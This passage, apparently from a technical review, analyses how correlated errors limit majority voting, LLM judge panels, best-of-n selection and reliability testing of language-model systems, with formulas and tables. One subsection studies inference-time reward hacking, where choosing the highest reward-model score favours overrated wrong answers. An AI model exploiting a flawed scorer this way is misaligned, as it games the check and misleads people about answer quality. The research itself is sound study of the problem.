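where p is the accuracy of each model, r is the correlation between hidden scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Eckhardt and Lee's limit for very large votes, applied to a bell curve of difficulty. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured an r of about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, even an unlimited number of them would fail on 13.9% of questions, compared with 20% for one model.

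### Panels of judges

Developers often use language models to judge other models' outputs, and using a panel of judges is supposed to cancel out individual quirks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first two tasks, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. For each of these three tasks, Kohli used 1,000 items that 100 people had labeled, and treated the most common human label as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses.

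| Task | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Predicted for independent judges | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

For the three language tasks, the prediction makes a rough allowance for difficulty. Kohli divided the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and recorded how often each judge gave each label in each group. A simulation then drew nine independent votes per item from those frequencies, 10,000 times. The simulation doesn't account for items that are easy for people but hard for language models, so joint errors on those items count as lost independence. The gap between 72% and 94% on MNLI therefore measures all the dependence that human disagreement doesn't explain,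 including ordinary differences in θ(x).

The human labels are also a weak point, because a judge that disagrees with a narrow human majority is not clearly wrong. But ambiguity cannot explain most of the overlap among the judges. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, and on 29 of those they chose the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were therefore wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the rate of about 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

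Changing the panel or the voting rule helped little. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different companies, and a smaller panel with the best judge from each company was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes. Removing any one of the six judges improved the panel's accuracy on MNLI, by up to 1.3 percentage points. Telling the judges to reason step by step increased their error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. On any task, weighting votes by past accuracy or estimating each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges.

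### Groups with unequal members

As with model-written programs, a vote can score lower than the best single model and still score higher than most of the group. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, and a vote of all fifteen scored 84.3%. They conclude that voting does not help because the models fail on the same questions.

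The models' scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of 74.6%. The vote beat that average by almost ten points and did better than eleven of the fifteen models. It scored below the top four partly because weak and strong models had equal votes, and partly because the models shared errors. Models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If the fifteen had failed independently, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of questions.

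Only five questions stumped all fifteen models, so selecting among their answers could reach at most 98.4% accuracy. At least one of the five was unfair because it was about a document the models had not received.

Chen found the same problem in smaller groups, of three models each. Across all 455 such groups drawn from fifteen models, a majority vote averaged 2 percentage points below the group's best member on a mixture of easier tests and 10 points below on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test.

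Routing each question to a single model keeps the best model from being outvoted, but the router has to recognize the questions on which another model would do better. On the easier mixture, the best model scored 92.3% and the ceiling was 96.7%. Chen tried four routers, and the most successful achieved about 9% of the possible gain between those scores, too little to distinguish from zero. One of the four, a language model that read each question and a summary of every model's strengths, chose the best overall model every time.

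### Groups chosen for similar quality and different errors

Mixing models works better if none of them is much weaker than the others. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro and compared votes of three different models with votes of three samples from the best one. The different models had an error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated samples. The mixed groups scored higher in all 60 random divisions of the data, by 1 to 5 percentage points and by 2.7 on average. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

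Fortuna and Bertalanič got a more modest result with the Fermi estimates. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the average error by 6.6% compared with groups of repeated answers from the same models, but none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than repeated answers from the single most accurate model.

Picking models from different families is not a reliable way to find a good mixture. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of open-weight models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

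p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When simple classifiers read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows how a less accurate partner can offset the benefit of diversity. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint acceptance from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the new partner accepts 25%, joint acceptance at the lower ρ is 9.5%.

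In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better predictor of correlated failure than model family. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file compressor. Two texts that compress much better together than separately share patterns. They then removed the similarity that remained after shuffling the characters, because it reflects only length and character frequencies.

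Models that were less alike by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. For each benchmark, Tieman and Markou picked the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five. Majority votes in these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, and slightly more correct ones, than votes in other groups of similar accuracy. Measuring diversity this way requires no answer key, so a developer could use the method on a new task. However, this comparison does not show whether the chosen groups beat the best single model.

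Some shared errors can also be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of contradictory claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If two models both accept both claims, they must share at least one error. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their text outputs were false, and this check alone could prove that at least 11% were false. The check misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

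### Choosing the voting threshold

A system that approves or rejects something, such as a code change, can require more than a simple majority of its judges to approve if accepting a bad change does more harm than rejecting a good one. The best threshold also depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose five judges each approve 80% of good changes and 25% of bad ones. In the first version of the example, all votes are independent. In the second, all five judges approve the same fifth of the bad changes, and each independently approves 6.25% of the rest, so each judge still approves 25% of bad changes overall. The table gives the weighted error total for 100 good and 100 bad changes, counting each rejected good change as 1 and each approved bad change as 4.

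| Approvals needed | Good changes rejected | Bad approved, independent | Bad approved, shared errors | Cost, independent | Cost, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 36.7% | 22.8% | 147 | 92 |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 10.4% | 20.2% | 47 | 87 |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 1.6% | 20.0% | 33 | 106 |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.1% | 20.0% | 68 | 147 |

Requiring four approvals is best if the judges' errors are independent, but three is best if they share errors, because a stricter rule rejects many more good changes and still accepts the bad ones that every judge approves. An engineer who measured each judge separately and assumed independence would require four approvals even when shared errors make three the better choice.

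Li and Hai tested this idea with 28 models and four tasks: checking factual claims, math solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They used half the items to measure each model's approval rates and the correlations between models, separately for good and bad cases. From these measurements, they chose a threshold for each group of three to nine voters at five loss ratios, then calculated the resulting losses on the other half.

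Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing thresholds under the assumption of independence reduced the loss to 52.50, and accounting for the measured correlations reduced it by a further 1.73 (95% interval 0.68 to 2.33), to 50.77. The two threshold methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, but about four-fifths of the total improvement came from adjusting the threshold to the penalties for errors and to each model's approval rates, which doesn't require measuring correlations. Majority voting over three samples from the same model barely reduced the loss, because the samples almost always voted alike. The test items came from the same four benchmarks as the items used for fitting, so a system with a different mix of cases would need new measurements.

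## Experiments with picking the best answer by score

Majority voting discards a correct answer when too few samples give it, whereas best-of-n can select a correct answer that appears only once if the scorer or checker recognizes it. With best-of-n, the rate at which the checker accepts wrong answers therefore matters most, and agreement among wrong answers matters much less than it does in voting.

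Some checkers are much more reliable than others. A proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, accepts only valid proofs. A test suite catches only the errors that its inputs trigger. A reward model, a model trained to score answers, gives an estimate that may be too high or too low.

### The ceiling set by false acceptances

Suppose that each sample for a given problem is right with probability p, and that the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The system draws n samples and returns one of the accepted answers at random, or nothing if the checker rejects them all. A sample is both right and accepted with probability tp, and both wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

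tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. More samples make it more likely that the checker will accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. If s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the checker accepts a given sample, then, as Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves, the system returns a right answer with probability

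(tp/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The table applies this to a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones.

| Samples | Returns right answer, p = 30% | Returns wrong answer, p = 30% | Returns right answer, p = 1% | Returns wrong answer, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.5% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 88% | 10% | 8% | 38% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 17% | 83% |

On the harder problem, a hundred samples include a right answer 63% of the time. But the system returns a right answer only 17% of the time, because about five wrong answers pass for every right one that does.

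Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 20 here. That turns odds of 3 to 7 into almost 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 99 into only about 1 to 5. For accepted answers to be right 90% of the time on the harder problem, the checker could accept at most about 0.1% of wrong answers. A checker that works well on problems a model often solves may be nearly useless on problems the model rarely solves, which are the ones that need many samples.

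### Proof assistants

With a proof assistant, f is zero, so every accepted proof is valid and the ceiling is 100%. The checker may still reject some valid proofs, for example because it runs out of time, but Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that this is a smaller problem, since the system can generate more samples. If 1% of samples are valid and the checker accepts every valid one, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of success.

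Best-of-n is still limited by the generator, since more sampling doesn't help on a problem the model never solves. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that best-of-n with exact scoring works if the model is likely enough to produce good answers. Roughly, N samples are enough to match a better source of answers, except on answers the model is at least N times less likely to produce than that source is.

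A proof assistant also checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives. If that statement mistranslates the original problem, a valid proof can still answer the wrong question.

### Test suites that miss errors

Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, to measure the effect of incomplete tests. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then checked it against the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The models ranged from small ones such as Vicuna 7B and Code Llama to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. Most models wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

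Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several models, passing programs were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they had. Most of the difference came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of passing programs were right.

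Stroebl and colleagues read ten of the wrong programs that had passed the original tests. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted them to integers, which the tests missed because they used only integers. Others failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

Iyengar seems to find the opposite, that the false-positive rate rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two studies define the rate differently. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass, so both results can be true. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 5% of its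 passing programs are wrong.

A strong model's errors are probably harder to catch because they are closer to being right. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a similar pattern when language models check written solutions. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to spot, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. A false-acceptance rate measured with one generator may therefore underestimate the rate for a better one.

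### The best number of attempts when errors are costly

A program that passes its tests but contains a bug can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each incorrect one, and counted returning no program as zero. They ignored the cost of computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested, and with a high enough penalty the best limit was zero.

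Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows why. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of incorrect ones. The table shows what happens if the system stops at the first program that passes.

| Maximum attempts | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Value, no penalty | Value, penalty of 1 | Value, penalty of 2 |
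|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The first attempt returns about five right programs for every wrong one. By the third attempt, most of the easy tasks are finished, so it adds more wrong programs than right ones. As with voting, the problem arises because some inputs are harder than others. For any one task, an accepted program is equally likely to be wrong at every attempt, but a growing share of the remaining tasks are hard.

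The low limits do not apply to every model. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly as attempts increased, so the best number of attempts was much higher when penalties were small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### Reward models and the highest score

A reward model gives each answer a score rather than accepting or rejecting it, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that this method, like voting, stopped improving after several hundred samples. Later researchers found cases in which accuracy falls as the number of samples grows.

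Choosing the highest of many imperfect scores favors answers that the reward model has overrated. This is a form of the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimization when more samples raise the score but lower the actual quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways quality can change as selection becomes stronger: it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

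Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the rise and fall by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of n draws from a bell curve is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). With few samples, the group with the higher mean usually wins. With enough samples, the group with the larger spread does. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger spread, the two maximums meet at about

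n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

If right answers score 2 points higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 2 instead, n* is about 7.

Yano and colleagues tested this on 2,878 problem-model pairs from Brown and colleagues' logs. The table gives accuracy for four reward models, over all the pairs and over those with reward hacking.

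| Reward model | All, 32 samples | All, 8,192 samples | Reward hacking, 32 samples | Reward hacking, 8,192 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

A fall in the last two columns is expected because they cover only cases with reward hacking. Over all the combinations, accuracy was still higher at 8,192 samples than at 32, so extra samples helped more often than they hurt.

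The bell-curve theory predicts more harm than this. In 71% of cases, right answers had the higher average score and wrong answers had the larger spread, which should eventually lead to a decline. In some of these cases, n* may be far above 8,192. The scores also don't quite follow bell curves. On GSM8K, wrong answers tended to have a long tail of very low scores, which increases their spread without making any of them more likely to be picked.

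Other reward models can lower accuracy over a whole benchmark. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of standard best-of-n on GSM8K rose and then fell as samples were added. Accuracy kept rising with the paper's remedy, called caution, which adapts the reinforcement learning principle of being pessimistic about uncertain estimates.

Yano and colleagues propose stopping sampling early instead. They fit two bell curves to the scores, assume the curve with the higher mean represents right answers, and stop at the estimated n*. With the Llama-based reward model in the table, this method raised accuracy in the reward-hacking cases from 5.7% to 11.6% and used 32% fewer samples. Overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

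Another remedy is a weighted vote, which adds up the scores of all samples that give the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. This makes one overrated sample less likely to win. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), weighted voting with eight or more samples beat both plain voting and best-of-n on AIME 2024 problems. It still returns a wrong answer if the model repeats it often and the scorer rates it highly.

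### Scorers that share the generator's mistakes

Developers often have a model check its own answers because this requires no second model. But the misconception that produces a wrong answer can also lead the model to accept it. The false-acceptance rate f is then highest on the problems where p is lowest, which lowers the ceiling where checking is most needed.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this directly with six vision-language models and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were to all the models. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. If a model accepts half of another model's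 wrong answers, these ratios mean it would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones on average. Even if they accepted every right answer, acceptance would multiply the odds of an answer being right by only 1.4. The false acceptance rate is probably lower on other material, since Jin and colleagues found it was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images than on medical ones.

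Hiding the proposed answer did not solve the problem, because a model answering the question from scratch gave the same wrong answer, or a compatible one, 79% of the time. It helped to have the model first identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then examine the image for that detail without seeing either answer. The full method cut false acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that hid the answer.

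Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in text. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more often answers accepted by a checking model were right than unfiltered ones. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in a different model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to those of the model they were checking.

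Training models to reason further reduced the benefit of self-checking. One reason may be that these models already check their work as they write, so the errors that remain are ones the same model has already failed to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older model families.

Self-checking is weakest on a model's own mistakes, and another experiment suggests that the model accepts them because they are plausible to it, not simply because it wrote them. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged wrong answers that it had not produced. It accepted 31% of the most plausible ones, 11% of the less plausible ones and 2% of unrelated ones. The results of Jin and colleagues are compatible with this explanation, because their analysis adjusts for how convincing an error is to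 models in general but not for how convincing it is to one particular model.

Using several other models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In data that Iyengar analyzed, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems passed at least six of eight language-model judges. A majority vote of nine judgments, each from a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, while a single judgment accepted 50.7%. The vote barely improved the final answers. On GPQA, replacing a single judgment with the vote reduced false acceptances by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples. More judgments raise the ceiling on accuracy for a problem only if they lower the false-acceptance rate relative to the rate at which right answers pass.

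A judge that reads the candidate answers may do no better than a majority vote. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compared the two in four multi-agent systems built on small models. Average accuracy was 55.5% to 56.2% with a judge and 56.0% to 56.7% with a vote. It was 58.8% to 59.9% with a judge that compared solutions at the step where they diverged and was trained on examples in which a popular answer could be wrong. On GSM8K, this judge picked the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right.

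### Tasks where more samples keep paying

The best-known evidence for drawing many samples comes from Brown and colleagues, who found that 250 attempts per issue solved far more real software issues than one attempt did. But the same tests identified successful attempts and determined the final score, so a wrong program that passed would have counted as a solution. Stroebl and colleagues found the gap on HumanEval only because they scored programs with separate, more thorough tests.

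Contest programming is a cleaner example. Iyengar chose a program using the few public tests that come with each problem, then scored it on the full set of tests. As the budget grew from 4 to 256 units, where one unit covers about one sample from an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of problems solved rose from 2.9% to 15.3%. Wrong programs rarely passed the public tests, so most of the remaining failures were problems that no model solved.

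With a learned scorer, accuracy can also keep rising on some tasks as more answers are sampled. Choosing by Weaver, a score that combines many judges and reward models, gave 86% accuracy on MATH-500 with four samples and 93% with 64. On GPQA, choosing by the same score gave only about 43%, worse than filtering answers with a single judgment (46% to 49%). A developer can test both methods on a few dozen problems with known answers to see which suits a task.

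Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in math, Sudoku and logic puzzles. Finding a solution to a large Sudoku can require a long search, but checking one only requires looking for repeated numbers, which an ordinary program can do without error. Checking helped less with questions about specialist facts, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

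## Acceptance tests of a system that votes

A few dozen problems may be enough to choose between two ways of combining answers, but a claim that a system fails only once in 100,000 inputs needs far stronger evidence. An assessor can't measure how often a single answer fails and calculate the system's failure rate from that. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, explain that researchers have found no simple way to set an upper limit on the correlation between the failures of a system's redundant parts, so the assessor has to evaluate the system as a whole.

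An acceptance test of a system that votes over a language model's answers should cover the whole system, which includes the model version, prompt, temperature, number of samples, voting rule and the software that decides whether two answers match. The tester should run this exact configuration on fresh inputs from the system's intended use and check the final output. An input is no longer fresh if a developer has used it to choose the prompt or the voting rule.

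### Tests that end without a failure

A system that fails with probability q on a random input passes N independent tests with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. If it passes them all, the tester can find the q for which

(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05

and claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is lower. A system with that failure rate or a higher one would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. For small q, the limit is close to 3/N.

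| Failure rate to rule out | Inputs without a failure, 95% confidence | Inputs without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its computer-based protection system went through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. By the formula, 5,000 successes give 99.3% confidence in that claim.

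If five samples each failed 1% of the time, and did so independently, a majority vote over them would fail about once in 100,000 inputs. Confirming that rate directly at 95% confidence takes about 304,000 inputs without a failure, while a few thousand inputs are enough to measure the 1%. Calculating the vote's failure rate from the single-sample rate is attractive because it requires far less testing.

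But suppose the model's most common answer is wrong on 0.1% of inputs. With many votes, the system fails on about 0.1% of inputs, a hundred times the calculated rate. The single-sample failure rate can be 1% with or without these persistent failures, so measuring it more precisely would not reveal them. Testing the voting system directly on 3,000 random inputs would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one. Refuting the calculated rate therefore takes about a hundredth of the inputs needed to confirm it.

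A system that only just meets its target will usually fail a test of this kind. At the calculated failure rate, 304,000 inputs produce three failures on average, and the system passes 5% of the time. If its failure rate is a tenth of the target, it passes 74% of the time. A tester can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but then needs about 482,000 inputs to support the same claim.

According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the safety standard IEC 61508 assumes, among other things, that the inputs to such tests occur in the same proportions as in real use, that the runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure, and that the tester detects every failure. A reactor protection system meets the independence condition because it normally resets after each shutdown. Twenty questions about the same document, by contrast, are not twenty independent tests of a language model, since one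 confusing passage could affect them all. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive more cautious limits for assessors who doubt that their tests are independent.

The test must detect every failure, which is a problem when another language model grades the answers. If the grader catches each failure with 50% probability, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles. If it shares the voting model's misconceptions, it may miss nearly all persistent failures, and the test then provides very little evidence about them.

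### Repeated runs and new inputs

Running 300 inputs ten times each provides much less evidence than running 3,000 different inputs once, although both produce 3,000 results. If the system always fails on 0.1% of inputs, a set of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of them, in which case all 3,000 runs succeed. A set of 3,000 different inputs has only a 5% chance of missing them. A perfect result on the 300 inputs therefore supports a claim that the system fails on at most about 1 in 100 inputs, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a perfect result on the 3,000.

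Voting makes repeated runs even less informative, because a vote is more consistent than a single sample. In the running example of easy and hard inputs, the error correlation is 0.49 between single samples and 0.66 between five-sample votes. By the formula for the effective number of votes, ten single samples on each input are equivalent to 1.9 independent results, and ten five-sample votes to only 1.4.

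Repeats can still be worthwhile if new inputs are expensive, for example because an expert has to work out each correct answer. Suppose a new input costs c times as much as one run. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per input that gives the most precise average failure rate is

n = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the most precise number of runs per input is one if an input costs the same as a run, two if it costs four times as much, and ten if it costs a hundred times as much. Bay and Yearick recommend running each problem about 1/ρ times, or twice for the models they studied, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. That is reasonable when inputs cost somewhat more than runs. If the costs are equal, one run per input is more precise, although estimating ρ requires at least two runs on some inputs.

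*Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) recommends a very different split, in which the number of prompts and the number of repeats both grow with the square root of the budget. With 3,000 calls, the formula gives about 34 prompts with 87 repeats each. This split also has a different purpose, which is to estimate how often a model's yes-or-no answer disagrees with its own most common answer, and that requires repeated runs. It is unsuitable for measuring correctness, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a self-consistency error of zero.

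### Butler and Finelli's argument

Aviation requires far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) argued that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such rates, whether the system used one version of the software or several. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight corresponds to an average time to failure of ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

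Independence would make it possible to calculate the voting system's failure probability from those of its versions. Suppose three versions run once a second and each fails once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion executions, which gives the system a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the probability is between zero and about 1% per hour.

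To narrow that range, engineers would have to measure how often the versions fail together. The system fails at least as often as any pair of versions fails together, so to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to show the same for each pair. Measuring such a rare event takes as long as testing the whole system.

A long test with no coincident failures doesn't show that the versions are independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts about three coincident failures in ten billion hours. If the real rate is one in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would still have a 92% chance of producing no coincident failure. The tester might then conclude that the versions are independent and calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

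Experiments can therefore refute independence, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot establish it for extremely reliable systems. Experimenters observe enough coincident failures only in systems that fail fairly often, so applying their results to much more reliable systems is extrapolation. Replacing the independence assumption with a formula that predicts coincident failures would not help, because checking the formula at such low failure rates would require testing many sets of programs for more than 100,000 years each.

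Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use but can process ten per second in a test, demonstrating the same reliability takes about 1.3 years. If it receives one input a month in use, the test takes 16 days.

Littlewood and Strigini made a similar argument in 1993, and in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) they wrote that its basic message was still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this moved the doubt to the test equipment and the "oracle", the mechanism that decides whether an output is right. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying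 Software Reliability*, likewise argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

Many uses of language models need only the failure rates in the table above, which can be tested directly. A test of 304,000 five-sample votes needs 1.5 million answers, fewer than Fortuna and Bertalanič collected in their study of Fermi problems. Obtaining 304,000 reliable correct answers to check the votes against is harder. An answer key with one mistake per 1,000 entries would produce about 300 apparent failures, and someone would have to investigate each one.

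### When multiplying probabilities is justified

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found one case in which multiplying the channels' probabilities gives a conservative estimate. Their system has two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may have no faults. The system can fail only if A fails on an input and B has a fault. Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on which input arrives, so a difficult input cannot make both conditions more likely. The system's failure probability is therefore at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B has a fault.

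If A fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and B has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the chance that both fail on an input is at most 1 in 100,000. The real risk is probably lower, because even a faulty B would handle many inputs correctly. The 1% is hard to justify, however, and an assessor's doubts about the two channels may be connected. Samples from a language model could not serve as channel B, but a short program that checks a completed Sudoku might, if the system can safely return nothing when the program rejects an answer.

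Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, consider an assessor who believes, without being certain, that two channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. Suppose each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and the assessor is 90% sure of this belief. If the belief is wrong, the worst case is that the channels always fail together. The probability of a joint failure is then at most 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of this comes from the 10% doubt, so making the individual channels more reliable helps much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

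### Measurements from one graded log

If a log records every sampled answer, the voted output and the correct answer, a tester can use it to measure both the system's reliability and the dependence between its samples. The invented log below covers 2,000 inputs, each with five samples and only one possible wrong answer. Of the 10,000 samples, 266 (2.66%) are wrong.

| Wrong samples out of five | Observed inputs | Expected if every sample failed independently |
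|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,880 | 1,747.8 |
| 1 | 60 | 238.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.00003 |

The vote fails on the 40 inputs (2.0%) where at least three samples are wrong, while a single sample fails on 2.66%. Both rates come from the same inputs, so the improvement cannot be due to an easier test set. On average, the vote corrects a randomly chosen sample on 20 inputs and replaces a right answer with a wrong one on about 7. If there were several possible wrong answers, the tester would need each sample's answer to determine the result of the vote, and should count wrong outputs separately from cases with no majority.

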